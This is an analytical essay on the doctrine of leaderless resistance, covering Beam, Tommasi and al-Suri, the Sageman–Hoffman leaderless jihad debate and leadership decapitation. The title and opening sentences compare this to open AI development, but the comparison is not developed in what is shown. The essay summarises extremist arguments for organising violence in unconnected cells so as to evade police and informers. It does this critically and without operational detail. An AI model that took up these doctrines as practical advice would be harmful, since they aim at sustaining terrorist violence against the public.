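# Leaderless resistance, the leaderless jihad debate, and whether open AI development is leaderless

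## What it means for a militant movement to have no leader

Leaderless resistance is the doctrine that militants should act alone or in very small cells, without orders from any command, united only by a shared cause. Its advocates, including the American white supremacist Louis Beam, whose essay on the subject circulated on the far right, argue that if a movement has no leaders, the police cannot end it by arresting or killing them. In 2008 the idea became central to a dispute about jihadism, the militant Islamist movement behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA case officer, argued that the main threat to the West now came from scattered local groups acting on their own initiative, which he called "leaderless jihad". Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, held that al-Qaeda's leadership was recovering in Pakistan and remained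 the chief danger. Open AI development now raises a similar question. Developers publish models for anyone to download, run and modify, and it is not obvious that removing any one person or company would stop the work.

### Three forms of organization

In a hierarchy, orders pass down from the top through fixed ranks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was an extreme example. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, ordered the attack, chose the subway lines, and controlled the cult's discipline and finances (Freeman 2014, *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*).

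A network of cells with a centre works more loosely. Local units make most of their own decisions, while a central group sets the aims or supplies what the units lack. Abimael Guzman, founder of the Shining Path, a Marxist insurgency in Peru, set the strategy for the whole organization, but as it grew he let his regional commanders decide whom to attack, when and how.

A movement joined only by ideas has no centre. People who have never met adopt the same cause and act in its name. The Animal Liberation Front, whose supporters act against businesses that use animals, openly advocates this model.

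Groups move between these categories. The Armed Islamic Group (GIA), which fought the Algerian government in the 1990s, began as a collection of roaming bands, and its third leader brought them and their rivals under one command in 1994. Freeman argues that growth more often reduces a founder's personal control, because he can supervise only so many people. He can then delegate to officials, as the Lebanese movement Hezbollah did with its secretary general, its governing council and its separate military, social and political divisions, or he can let the lower levels decide for themselves. Either course makes the founder easier to replace, but in Hezbollah's case a central authority still gives the orders. An organization can therefore survive the loss of its leader without being leaderless in any sense.

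### What leaders supply

Freeman divides a leader's work into inspiration and operational guidance. Operational guidance includes setting strategy, choosing particular attacks, and running the organization. For the argument about jihadism, it helps to consider inspiration and each of these three tasks separately.

Orders set the target, date and attackers for a particular attack. Asahara gave them constantly, while Guzman gave hardly any in his later years.

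Training and money turn willing people into capable ones, and they often come without orders. Sageman's (2009) *Testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* gives the example of Ramzi Yousef, who built the bomb that exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993. Yousef had trained extensively in camps that al-Qaeda funded, but he never belonged to al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda also gave $10,000 to Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport at the end of 1999, and expected him to raise the rest, which he did by robbery. Freeman compares Osama bin Laden in this period to a venture capitalist, because others brought him their plans and he decided which to back.

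Strategy is the choice of an enemy and of the means to use against him. Bin Laden's main contribution was to tell jihadists to stop fighting their own governments, the "near enemy", and attack the United States and its allies, the "far enemy". Someone who hears this advice on a recording can follow it without ever speaking to bin Laden. Strategy also includes restraint, which may come from leaders. *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), which examines militant organizations in the Middle East and North Africa, reports that those without centralized leadership were more prone to attack civilians.

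Inspiration makes people willing to fight. Militancy poses what economists call a collective action problem: everyone who shares the cause would benefit from victory, but each fighter risks prison or death and so has a reason to leave the fighting to others. A charismatic leader can overcome this through followers' personal devotion. An ideology can do it by leading followers to judge sacrifices by the group's good instead of their own. Inspiration also outlasts its source more easily than anything else a leader provides. The sociologist Max Weber described how a founder's charisma becomes "routinized", meaning that rituals, symbols and texts come to carry it. Bin Laden's writings and videos did this for his version of jihad.

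A movement may have no one giving orders and still depend on leaders in other ways. Suppose three friends pick their own target and date, but one of them learned to make explosives in a foreign camp, and all three chose the target because a leader abroad had persuaded them it was legitimate. Nobody commanded them, but without the camp they might lack the skill to carry out the plot. Whether such a group is leaderless depends on which of the four functions of leadership one means, and writers on jihadism have often used the word without saying which they mean.

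### Decapitation and the claim of immunity

Decapitation means killing or capturing a group's leaders in order to weaken or end the group. Freeman calls an operation successful if the leader dies or goes to prison, and effective if violence falls notably as a result. His theory predicts that decapitation is most likely to be effective where the leader provides both inspiration and guidance, and least likely where he provides neither.

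Freeman's three case studies fit the prediction reasonably well. After the Japanese police captured Asahara in May 1995, Aum shrank into a small sect that renounced violence. Peruvian police captured Guzman in 1992, and the Shining Path split when he called for peace from his cell; his successor could not hold it together. The GIA, by contrast, lost its first two leaders in 1993 and 1994, while it was still a loose alliance of bands, and kept up the pace of its attacks. But the evidence is thin, and Freeman presents the cases as tests of plausibility, not as proof of the theory. The Shining Path's decline also has other explanations. When the police captured Guzman, they seized a computer holding details of thousands of members, and they arrested more than 1,000 of them within weeks. Armed peasant groups were also defeating the insurgents in the countryside.

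From this reasoning it is a short step to the claim that a leaderless movement is immune to decapitation. Where nobody supplies anything essential, nobody's removal should matter. The claim rests on four premises, and each of them could be false while the others are true:

1. Attackers choose their own targets and timing, so the loss of any leader cancels no attack.
2. Attackers find skills, money and weapons for themselves, so closing a camp or stopping a flow of funds disables few of them.
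3. The cause and its strategy circulate in texts, recordings and websites, and go on attracting recruits after the people who first set them out are dead or in prison.
4. Cells do not know one another, so the capture of one member, or of a prominent figure, reveals little about the rest.

If all four hold, killing or capturing leaders will not notably reduce the violence. But police can still break up cells one at a time, and a movement that survives the loss of its leaders may achieve very little. Survival also does not prove that a movement is leaderless. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Abbas al-Musawi, in 1992, and the organization went on attacking Israel under his successor.

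The Penn State World Campus course page *Where is the Threat Today?* attributes to Sageman the strong claim that decapitating al-Qaeda cannot bring victory, because al-Qaeda is a social network and not an organization. His Senate testimony was more careful. He said that American drone strikes had "dramatically thinned the ranks" of al-Qaeda's leaders and cadres in Pakistan, and that Western counter-terrorism was close to eliminating the organization. He thought only the wider movement acting in al-Qaeda's name was leaderless. Much confusion comes from treating the organization and the movement as one thing, and al-Qaeda's history explains why people did so.

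### Al-Qaeda from 1988 to 2007

Al-Qaeda grew out of the war against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan (1979–1989). Bin Laden, the son of a Saudi construction magnate, and Abdullah Azzam, a Palestinian cleric, ran a bureau that sent foreign volunteers to the fighting. When Moscow announced its withdrawal in April 1988, the two men agreed to keep their organization alive as a headquarters for later campaigns. *Revisiting the Early Al Qaeda* (Bergen and Cruickshank, 2012) dates the founding to August of that year. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, bin Laden was by then clearly in charge of what was, on paper, a hierarchy, with an advisory council and committees for military, financial, political and media affairs. Azzam disagreed with bin Laden about where to fight next, but after a car bomb killed Azzam in November 1989, bin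 Laden had no rival left.

Al-Qaeda's relations with other militants were much looser. Bin Laden moved to Sudan in 1991 and set up a coordinating council that included his own people and the leaders of groups from Egypt, Algeria, Somalia and elsewhere, which remained independent. Some of his closest associates were peers who took no orders from him. The commission warns against labeling attacks of the early 1990s "al Qaeda operations" too freely, but says ignoring the connections would be just as misleading. Analysts faced the same difficulty in attributing attacks after 2001.

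Sudan expelled bin Laden in 1996 and he returned to Afghanistan, which the Taliban were then conquering. He declared war on the United States in February 1998, and in August al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. By Sageman's account, al-Qaeda funded most of the training camps in Afghanistan in these years. The largest could hold hundreds of novices, and a select few stayed for up to a year. Al-Qaeda could therefore pick its recruits from a large pool, as it did for the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people. Its leaders directed the operation, paid for it in full and kept in touch with the men who carried it out.

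The American invasion in the autumn of 2001 destroyed the camps. The surviving leaders around bin Laden settled mainly in Pakistan's border region, and writers call this group al-Qaeda Central. Training continued on a far smaller scale. Sageman, drawing on trial records, describes rented compounds, and in one case two tents in a goat patch, where a private instructor taught at most a dozen paying students for two days to three weeks. Larger facilities appeared in Pakistan's Waziristan region after tribal leaders and the government agreed to a series of truces between 2004 and 2006, but even these took only about twenty trainees at a time.

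Meanwhile the attacks in Europe began to look different. In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. The bombers came from several countries but had planned and prepared the attack in Spain. On 7 July 2005 four men killed 52 people on London's transport system. Most of the bombers had been born and raised in Britain, and at first they seemed to have acted without help from abroad. A year later British police broke up a plot to destroy airliners over the Atlantic. Those plotters had been in almost daily contact with al-Qaeda in Pakistan.

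### Who was in charge in 2008

Most of the dispute over these events is about whether a plot was directed, affiliated or autonomous. In a directed plot, an organization's leaders order or control the attack. In an affiliated plot, members have received training or money from an organization or had contact with it, whether or not it controlled them. In an autonomous plot, members have no operational tie to any organization, though an organization's ideas may have inspired them. A directed plot is nearly always affiliated too, and the hard cases are affiliated plots in which nobody can show that an organization's leaders ordered or controlled the attack.

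After the London bombings, commentators began to speak of "homegrown" terrorism. Crone and Harrow (2010) show in *Homegrown terrorism in the West, 1989-2008* that the word mixed the idea that the attackers belonged to the country they attacked with the idea that they acted independently of groups abroad. When it emerged that at least two of the London bombers had travelled to Pakistan and met militants there, some observers concluded that the cell was less homegrown than they had supposed, although the new evidence concerned the bombers' autonomy, not whether they were British. "Affiliated" is also ambiguous. Sageman uses it for plots directed by a group allied with al-Qaeda, while Crone and Harrow use it in the broader sense given above. The broader sense is more useful because it covers people who received help but not orders.

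Sageman counted the Madrid bombings as inspired by al-Qaeda but autonomous. Crone and Harrow agreed that the initiative came from inside Spain, but they classed the attack as affiliated because the bombers had several links to jihadist circles in North Africa and the Middle East. Such choices affect how many attacks are counted as autonomous.

The evidence was also slow to appear and easy to misread. Al-Qaeda Central rarely claimed its operations in the West, so its silence after an attack proved nothing. Other groups made false claims, as when Baitullah Mehsud, who led the Pakistani Taliban, took credit for a mass shooting in New York State and a power cut in the American Midwest. Even a confirmed meeting between plotters and an al-Qaeda commander could be read as an order or as polite approval of something the plotters had already decided to do.

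Both sides had evidence. Most European cases showed few orders from Pakistan, but several of the most serious involved training. Hoffman could also cite the American intelligence agencies, which, according to the Penn State page, concluded in their joint assessments that al-Qaeda had rebuilt its leadership and ranks in Pakistan. Sageman did not deny that the leadership was dangerous, but he thought it was contained. Freeman later agreed that al-Qaeda had become more a movement than an organization, but his account of its independent cells relies partly on Sageman's book, so his agreement adds less than it seems to. By 2010 Michael Leiter, head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, no longer chose between the two views. Long War Journal's *US official explains National Counterterrorism Center’s view of the enemy* (2010) reports that he listed al-Qaeda in Pakistan, its affiliates elsewhere,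 and homegrown extremists who did not necessarily receive its guidance as three threats side by side.

Police forces with limited budgets found it harder to avoid choosing between the two views. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, wrote in 2009 that if Hoffman was right, police should share intelligence and track people who trained abroad. If Sageman was right, they should look for the sources of radicalization in their own communities, where a group might form without any member leaving the country.

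## The doctrine of leaderless resistance, from Amoss and Beam to al-Suri

The idea that militants can operate without leaders is decades older than the argument between Sageman and Hoffman. Amoss, an American intelligence officer, seems to have coined the phrase "leaderless resistance" during the Cold War, and Beam, a Texan Klansman, made it into a doctrine for the far right. Al-Suri, a Syrian who had trained fighters in al-Qaeda's camps, later developed a jihadist version after his own side's defeat.

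### Where the idea came from

Ulius Louis Amoss (1895–1961) served in the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. In 1946 he founded International Services of Information, a private organization that collected intelligence abroad and circulated it in newsletters. The University of Oregon Libraries' *Ulius L. Amoss papers* credits him with the phrase "leaderless resistance". Accounts differ on what he meant. Wikipedia's *Ulius Louis Amoss* connects the phrase with resistance cells whose members had made contact with American intelligence. Louis Beam, who took the idea from him, says Amoss was mainly worried about a Communist takeover of the United States.

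The date is also in doubt. Beam (1992), in *Leaderless Resistance*, says that Amoss first wrote of the concept on 17 April 1962, but Amoss had died the previous November. Wikipedia's *Leaderless resistance* puts the idea in the early 1950s. Amoss was running a private intelligence service by 1953, when Folliard (1953), in *Global Private Eye Dwells In Constant Air of Mystery*, profiled him for the Washington Post. His organization published a periodical called *INFORM*, which his widow, Mary Veronica Amoss, edited after his death. She may have printed an older text of his in April 1962, and Beam may have mistaken the date of the issue for the date of the idea. This is a guess, but Beam clearly knew little about Amoss.

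Jeffrey Kaplan (1997), in an article also titled *Leaderless Resistance*, gave a rival account. He argued that the method developed in the early 1970s with the National Socialist Liberation Front (NSLF), an American neo-Nazi group led by Joseph Tommasi, and that Beam later gave it a comprehensive definition. Tommasi had belonged to the National Socialist White People's Party, the successor to the American Nazi Party, until it removed him in 1973. Many in the movement hoped that the American public would one day become a revolutionary majority. Tommasi thought this was unrealistic, and that the few who were committed enough should take up arms themselves.

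Tommasi wanted small numbers to fight because he thought the masses would never join them, whereas Beam mainly worried that large groups could not keep secrets. The NSLF was also not leaderless. It had a name, a journal and, after a member of Tommasi's old party murdered him in 1975, a succession of leaders, the last of whom, Karl Hand, closed it in 1986. Kaplan (2022), in *No Longer Alone*, treats the group as an example of failure, because Hand and another of its leaders, David Rust, took up arms as Tommasi had urged and received long prison terms. Kaplan's dates for the group vary, and here he puts it in the 1960s. Part of the confusion may come from the name, which an earlier body had used since April 1969. Historians disagree about who founded that body, according to Wikipedia's *National Socialist Liberation Front*. Tommasi arguably urged American neo-Nazis towards this kind of violence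 before Beam did, but the phrase "leaderless resistance" came from Amoss, and Beam was the one who argued at length that a movement should have no organization at all.

### Beam's three premises

Beam was born in Texas in 1946, served in Vietnam as a helicopter gunner, and joined the Ku Klux Klan when he came home in 1968. In the early 1980s he moved to the Idaho compound of Aryan Nations, a neo-Nazi organization that made him its "ambassador at large". The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which monitors antisemitism and extremism, says in *Extremism in America* (1999) that people generally consider him the first important proponent of leaderless resistance.

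Beam's essay carries the date 1983, but the version he printed in February 1992 refers to events of 1987 and 1991, so he must have reworked it. In April 1987 a federal grand jury indicted Beam and 13 other white supremacists for conspiring to overthrow the government, and a year later a jury at Fort Smith, Arkansas, acquitted all of them. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Louis Beam*, he then founded a magazine, mockingly titled *The Seditionist*, in which the revised essay appeared. In August 1992 federal agents besieged the cabin of Randy Weaver, a white separatist, at Ruby Ridge, Idaho. Weaver's wife, his son and a federal marshal died. Two months later the pastor Pete Peters called a meeting about the deaths at Estes Park, Colorado, where participants read Beam's essay. Its warnings about the government must have seemed more plausible to them than they would have in 1983.

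Beam begins with the pyramid, the normal shape of armies, companies and churches. He argues that an informer inside a pyramid can destroy everything below his own level and often much of what is above it, and that electronic surveillance can expose the chain of command. Kaplan's history mostly supports him. By the 1990s the FBI and private watchdogs had informers throughout the American far right. Kaplan owns a snapshot of three Klansmen, one of whom was reporting to the FBI and another to the ADL. Formal organization also exposes a group to lawsuits, which Beam's essay doesn't mention, although his own Klan group had been sued. In 1981 the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organization, won injunctions that shut five of the group's paramilitary camps. A civil judgment in 2000 nearly ended Aryan Nations.

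Still, Beam overstates the danger of infiltration. Informers can tell the police who belongs to a group and what its members intend, but prosecutors still have to convince a jury. At Fort Smith they tried most of the principal leaders of the racist right and convicted none of them. Informers can infiltrate small cells too, but small cells limit the loss. Beam's considered claim is only that separate cells give the government no single chance to destroy a significant part of the movement.

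A harder problem is where the members of these cells come from. Beam concedes that the existing groups are useful for indoctrinating newcomers and spreading propaganda, but he expects the government to crush them, and informers were already inside them. Someone who learned the cause at an Aryan Nations gathering and then withdrew to act alone might already be in an informer's report. Beam's cells would be safest if their members had never been near the movement, but then it is unclear how they would have come to share its ideas. Books and computer networks partly solve this problem today, but few people had access to such networks when he wrote.

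His second premise concerns cells with a central headquarters, and he takes the Communists as his model. He says their cells knew nothing of one another but all took direction from the centre, so the police could destroy one without harming the rest. He claims, without giving a source, that at least six such cells operated inside the American government during the Second World War and that the authorities found only one. Such a system needs elaborate organization, money from the top and outside support, and Beam says his own side has none of them. That leaves what he calls, after Amoss, the "phantom cell", a small group or an individual with no headquarters and no contact with other such cells.

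The Order, an underground group that friends of Beam's formed at Aryan Nations, poses a problem for this premise. It had a leader, Robert Mathews, and funded itself by robbing armored cars, without a foreign sponsor. So a militant group in the 1980s could find its own money and direction, at least for a while. But The Order's campaign lasted about two years and ended with Mathews dead and many of its members in prison, which Beam could fairly say supports his first premise.

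The argument also works by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of options. Beam considers the pyramid, the cell system and leaderless resistance, and assumes that the fight must go on in some form. Someone who accepted his first two premises might instead conclude that armed struggle was hopeless. Beam is franker about this than his followers tend to be. He calls leaderless resistance "a child of necessity" and grants that much could be said against it. Kaplan judges that the American far right came to it out of despair, after prosecutions, lawsuits and informers had left its members unable to trust one another.

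Beam's argument depends most on the third premise, because it explains how phantom cells could work together at all. "No one need issue an order to anyone", he writes, because people who share a philosophy tend to react to events in similar ways. They learn what is happening from newspapers, leaflets and computers, and they act when they think the time is ripe or take their cue from others who have acted before them. His proof is the committees of correspondence, through which American colonists organized opposition to Britain before the Revolution. By his own account, though, the committees passed information from colony to colony, and phantom cells are supposed to have no communication with one another. And the colonists won with a Congress, an army under one commander and help from France, not through committees.

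The far right's outlook was also less uniform than Beam supposes. As Kaplan describes it, the movement in Beam's day included Christian Identity believers, racist worshippers of the Norse gods, tax protesters, Holocaust deniers and the followers of several rival would-be führers. Aryan Nations once invited skinheads to its annual gathering, and their drunkenness offended the strait-laced Identity Christians. Without a leader, people this different would probably choose different enemies and times to act.

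Others can take their cue from an attack only if they understand what it was for. Joseph Paul Franklin, whom the American Nazi Party had expelled, acted entirely alone over a long career of attacks on interracial couples and prominent supporters of integration. He never claimed his crimes for the cause, so the police and the public treated them as local murders. This helped him stay free for so long, but it also meant that for years his crimes had no effect on the movement. His influence came through *Hunter*, a 1989 novel loosely based on his career and written by William Pierce, who led the neo-Nazi National Alliance. Franklin's case suggests that an attacker who hides his motive is harder to catch but sets no example, a trade-off that Beam does not discuss.

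The internet has since strengthened this premise considerably. In 1984 Beam and two others set up the Aryan Nations Liberty Net, which the SPLC describes as the first white supremacist online bulletin board. Kaplan thinks Beam was ahead of his time, because the web reached a mass audience only in the later 1990s. The man who killed 51 Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 broadcast the attack as it happened, and Kaplan expects each such killer to quote the one before. That is very close to what Beam meant by taking a cue. Kaplan also argues that these men are hardly alone. He doubts that Anders Breivik, who carried out the 2011 massacre in Norway, would have acted without the online community that fed his beliefs. Such a community supplies much of the inspiration a leader would otherwise provide, though it issues no orders.

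Beam's model gains these advantages by giving up coordination. He says that a movement needs unity of purpose, not unity of organization, and he hopes for a thousand small cells that would be a nightmare for any intelligence service. He never explains how their separate acts would add up to the defeat of a government. No one in such a movement can concentrate its strength, forbid a target that would disgust possible supporters, or call a halt and negotiate. Skill also suffers, since Beam makes each participant responsible for acquiring his own. Kaplan concludes that most lone attackers of the twentieth century achieved little and went to prison.

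### Belew's objection and the Oklahoma City bombing

The historian Kathleen Belew thinks writers have too readily taken Beam's doctrine as a description of his movement. In *Bring the war home* (2018) she describes the soldiers of the white power movement as highly organized cadres with a common worldview, not as lone wolves. In an interview with Roberto Sirvent for Black Agenda Report, she said the movement united neo-Nazis, Klansmen, skinheads and radical tax resisters in a guerrilla war on the federal government. In her view leaderless resistance was useful partly because it let activists "disguise the extent of their organizing", in the words of Boston Review's *Kathleen Belew*. If each crime looks like the work of a loner, investigators have less reason to search for anyone who trained or paid him.

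There is good evidence for some of this. Three Way Fight (2019), a blog that reviewed the book, highlights the activists' pioneering use of computer bulletin boards in the early 1980s, which gave scattered groups a common channel. Mathews gave members of The Order Beam's essays and a document that named Beam, under the code name "Lone Star", as the future civilian leader of the western part of the country. Choosing a regional leader in advance fits poorly with a belief in having no leaders.

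Belew also stresses *The Turner Diaries*, Pierce's 1978 novel about a successful white revolution. Origins' *"Lone Wolves" No More* reports her view that the movement used it as a manual and that its leaders took leaderless resistance from it, with cells that were only "ostensibly unconnected". The novel is therefore another possible source of the doctrine, though an inexact one. Its heroes belong to a network that carries out coordinated attacks, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Surprising Roots of Recent White Extremism*. That network is closer to the centrally directed cells that Beam thought his side could not sustain.

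Belew's case is stronger for the early 1980s than for the years after Beam published. The Order, the bulletin boards and the conspiracy that prosecutors alleged at Fort Smith all predate 1992. For the 1990s, Kaplan describes a movement that the authorities had broken up and whose members suspected each other of being informers. Both historians may be right, each about a different decade. The Fort Smith acquittals do not refute Belew, since a jury that is not sure of a conspiracy must acquit even if there was one. But Beam openly allowed some of the links she describes, such as shared books and computer networks. Her objection is stronger against those who read the essay as a description of the movement than against Beam, who was recommending a way of acting that he thought others had yet to adopt.

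The Oklahoma City bombing is the most concrete case in the dispute. On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh, an army veteran, bombed a federal building there with help from Terry Nichols, killing 168 people. Kaplan's later work treats the two men as an autonomous cell that acted partly in revenge for the 1993 siege at Waco, Texas, where 76 members of the Branch Davidians, a religious sect, died. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Belew, McVeigh insisted that he had acted almost entirely alone, but there is evidence that he saw himself as a soldier in a coordinated underground.

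McVeigh's denial is weak evidence, because a believer in leaderless resistance would have had good reason to protect his helpers. But his view of himself as a soldier does not prove that he belonged to an organization either, since people can see themselves as soldiers for a group that has never given them orders. Whether the plot was affiliated or autonomous depends on whether anyone else trained, paid or supplied McVeigh and Nichols on a group's behalf. The bombing of a federal building in *The Turner Diaries*, a novel by the leader of a neo-Nazi organization, may have inspired McVeigh, but that would not make the leader part of the plot.

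In his 1997 article, Kaplan also considered whether the attack was a call for mass mobilization instead of leaderless resistance. On that reading, McVeigh wanted to set off a general uprising, a hope Tommasi had dismissed twenty years earlier. The two readings are compatible, since mobilization concerns the plot's purpose and leaderless resistance concerns its organization. The bombing looks organized the way Beam recommended, by a tiny group with a shared ideology and no commander whom anyone has convincingly identified.

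### Why al-Suri gave up on secret organizations

Abu Mus'ab al-Suri is the pen name of Mustafa Setmariam Nasar, who was born in Aleppo in 1958 and left his engineering studies in 1980 to join an armed offshoot of Syria's Muslim Brotherhood. He was in Baghdad in February 1982 when the Syrian army crushed the uprising at Hama and killed more than ten thousand people. In much of his later writing, beginning with a 900-page book in 1991, he tried to explain that defeat. He settled in Spain, trained volunteers in Afghanistan, and in the mid-1990s worked in London on the newsletter of Algeria's GIA. By 1998 he was back in Afghanistan, where he ran a camp that took money from bin Laden but stayed independent. The London Review of Books' *Architect of Global Jihad*, a review of Brynjar Lia's biography, notes that he was more likely to cite Mao than Muhammad. His scheme resembles Beam's, but he drew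 it from the defeat at Hama and the literature on guerrilla war.

Al-Suri gave his reasons in lectures filmed at the camp in the summer of 2000. Cruickshank and Hage Ali watched more than twenty hours of the tapes for *Abu Musab Al Suri* (2007). Al-Suri told his students that secret hierarchical organizations had failed to attract Muslims because young men feared that one mistake by someone else would lead the police to them. Others, he said, did not want to join an organization but had no idea how to act on their beliefs without one. He also cited the pressure that hostile governments were putting on militants everywhere. He drew a diagram of al-Qaeda's structure to show how easily the authorities could trace its cells back to one leader and round them all up.

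The diagram repeats Beam's first premise, but the point about recruitment is new. Beam says little about people deterred by the danger, except that he is glad to be rid of the half-hearted. Al-Suri wants these people, and thinks the secret organization itself keeps them away. In terms of the collective action problem, he hopes to make taking part less risky, so that more people who already share the cause will act on it. His slogan was that the resistance belongs to the whole Islamic nation and not to an elite. Lia, a Norwegian scholar of jihadism, writes in the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Suri's Doctrines for Decentralized Jihadi Training* that revolutionary theorists of every kind have had this ambition, without much success.

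Al-Suri developed the case in *The Call to Global Islamic Resistance*, a 1,600-page book that he wrote in hiding after the fall of the Taliban and released online around the end of 2004. He argues that two changes had made the old type of group obsolete. Since the Cold War, governments had cooperated far more closely against militants and closed their safe havens one after another. In his view, the West had also moved from indirect to direct occupation of Muslim land since American troops arrived in Saudi Arabia in 1990. He thought the old groups' aim of revolution in a single country would have to wait until Muslims had driven the invaders out.

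Lia sums up the remedy with al-Suri's most famous phrase, *nizam, la tanzim*, "a system, not an organization". Al-Suri meant a pattern of action that anybody could adopt, alone or with a few trusted friends, with no organizational tie to the movement's leaders. He called this "individual terrorism" and paired it with what he called open fronts, such as Bosnia and Chechnya, where fighters held territory and fought openly from fixed bases. He preferred the fronts, but they are hard to open, so he concluded that most jihadists would have to act on their own.

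### What he kept at the centre

Although al-Suri despised hierarchy, he still wanted leaders to provide "general guidance". Each small cell would also have its own leader. A common aim, a common doctrinal program and a program of self-education would hold the movement together, and someone would have to write and update those programs. He complained that many of the tens of thousands of men who had trained in Afghanistan had gone home with no intention of fighting, because nobody had given them the right ideas first. So he put ideological teaching ahead of weapons training, and in his own camp he concentrated on men who would go on to recruit others.

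Al-Suri also wrote in his 2004 book that individual initiatives needed strategic direction and a general appearance of unity. Cruickshank and Hage Ali interpret this to mean crediting the scattered attacks to al-Qaeda. He distrusted bin Laden and mocked his love of publicity, yet praised him lavishly in public after 2001, apparently because he thought the cause needed a figurehead. He also seems to have accepted some authority. He had sworn allegiance to the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, and a London Islamist told Cruickshank and Hage Ali that the September 2001 attacks angered al-Suri because bin Laden had gone ahead without Omar's permission.

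Of the four things that leaders supply, al-Suri gives up orders altogether. He moves training from the camps in Afghanistan to homes and neighborhoods across the Muslim world, and leaves strategy and inspiration to a few senior figures, including himself. His doctrine is more modest than Beam's, which expects news and a shared philosophy to replace leaders entirely, and it is more vulnerable to the loss of its senior figures. Pakistani agents captured al-Suri in Quetta in late 2005. Cruickshank and Hage Ali called his capture one of the most significant breakthroughs in the war on terrorism, even though they expected his tapes and writings to go on influencing others. The importance they gave it suggests that jihadism still needed strategists.

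### Whether anyone followed the scheme

Cruickshank and Hage Ali make the largest claim for al-Suri's influence, arguing that al-Qaeda largely adopted his formula after it lost its Afghan bases. They point to the attacks that small, locally recruited cells initiated in Bali, Casablanca, Istanbul, Madrid and London. Spain indicted Amer Azizi, one of his students at the camp, over the Madrid attack. But Cruickshank and Hage Ali admit that they cannot prove any of the bombers had read him, and that the cells do not fit his formula perfectly. The Madrid group had ties to established jihadists elsewhere in Europe, and the London bombers went to Pakistan, where an al-Qaeda production team filmed their leader. They think the important point is that the cells first formed on their own. This shows that local initiative was possible, which nobody disputes, but not where the idea came from.

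Lia is more cautious and finds "no hard evidence" that al-Suri was behind any of the attacks that others have attributed to him. The London Review of Books adds that the American army probably did more than al-Suri to decentralize the movement. Al-Suri himself estimated that the invasion of Afghanistan and the campaign that followed killed or captured 80 per cent of al-Qaeda's cadres, and the survivors had few options besides decentralizing. Cruickshank and Hage Ali grant that al-Suri may simply have seen the future more clearly than others.

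If al-Suri had persuaded al-Qaeda's leaders to decentralize, they should have kept their distance from attackers even after they could direct them again, whereas if circumstances had forced them to, they should have returned to giving orders. The 2006 airliner plot, which came to light after Cruickshank and Hage Ali had finished their article, fits the second explanation, since al-Qaeda in Pakistan was in close touch with the plotters. One plot does not settle the question, and Sageman and Hoffman went on to dispute how typical it was.

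Phillip Etches's *A Man, A Plan, So What?* (2019) tested al-Suri's influence more systematically on al-Qaeda in Iraq, the insurgent group that later became the Islamic State. It compared the group's conduct between 2003 and 2011 with the advice in *The Call* on ten points. The group matched the book on three of the four points about organization: existing social networks had little influence over it, it grew deliberately, and it set up separate branches for propaganda, finance and supply. It matched on only one of the five points about operations, by trying to disrupt the work of government. Al-Suri advised insurgents to win over the population, avoid provoking a crackdown early on, and not defend territory too soon. Al-Qaeda in Iraq instead bullied the tribes, set out to provoke a sectarian war, and fought two battles for Fallujah. Its campaign also did not develop through the stages al-Suri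 had laid out.

The one mismatch on organization is the most relevant to the question of leadership. Al-Suri's most distinctive advice was to keep only weak links between commanders, with shared ideas in place of regular contact. Al-Qaeda in Iraq instead had defined posts for intelligence, finance and information, and its commanders met to plan attacks together, although local commanders made many decisions themselves. The three matches are weaker evidence of his influence, because many insurgent groups try to grow deliberately and keep their supporting branches separate. Etches asks whether agreement between a strategist and an insurgency shows influence or only that the strategist understood how such wars go. His comparison also covers only half of al-Suri's scheme. Iraq was what al-Suri called an open front, so the comparison has little bearing on whether individuals elsewhere followed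 his advice to act alone.

The theory did better as propaganda. The United States inadvertently helped by announcing a $5 million reward for al-Suri a few weeks before his book appeared, which made a little-known author famous. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, praised his work in a 2008 book. Evidence of his influence on the Islamic State is mixed. Firstpost's *Al Qaeda 2.0*, which is not a strong source, says that the first issue of the group's magazine *Dabiq* summarized his strategy without naming him. Etches cites a later issue whose author said that the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq knew al-Suri's ideas but had not embraced them. The terrorism analyst Clint Watts, whom Etches quotes, observed that jihadists like quick solutions, and the book's length probably limited its influence.

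In 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language magazine that printed short translated extracts from al-Suri's *The Call* for readers in the West. The branch had commanders and training camps, and had prepared the man who tried to bring down an airliner over Detroit in December 2009. Its leaders used al-Suri's scheme for sympathizers they could not reach, while still giving orders to the men they could reach.

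## Sageman's case that jihadism had become a bottom-up movement

By 2008, Sageman thought al-Qaeda's leaders could reach very few of their sympathizers in the West. In *Leaderless Jihad*, published that year, he argued that small groups of friends were adopting the cause and planning attacks without those leaders. He thought jihadist groups had always formed from below, and that police pressure and the internet had now separated the newer ones from the organization they wanted to join. His explanation does not depend on anyone having read Beam or al-Suri.

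### How he studied terrorists

Sageman had a background in psychiatry and political sociology. He wrote in *The old Al Qaeda has faded* (2008) that running CIA programs in Afghanistan in the 1980s taught him how hard it is to get groups of people to carry out operations. After September 2001 he began to chart the friendships and family ties among al-Qaeda's members. He did this outside the government, which he thought was too attached to theories of command and control.

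In the first chapter of *Leaderless Jihad*, Sageman argues for a middle level of analysis, which studies how people in groups influence one another. Many writers look instead for something wrong with the individual terrorist, but in forty years psychologists had failed to find a terrorist personality. Others look for root causes in society, and Sageman objects that conditions such as poverty change slowly, while terrorist campaigns often rise and fall quickly. He also distrusts interviews, because people misremember their motives and tidy them up afterwards, and he distrusts conclusions drawn from a single vivid case.

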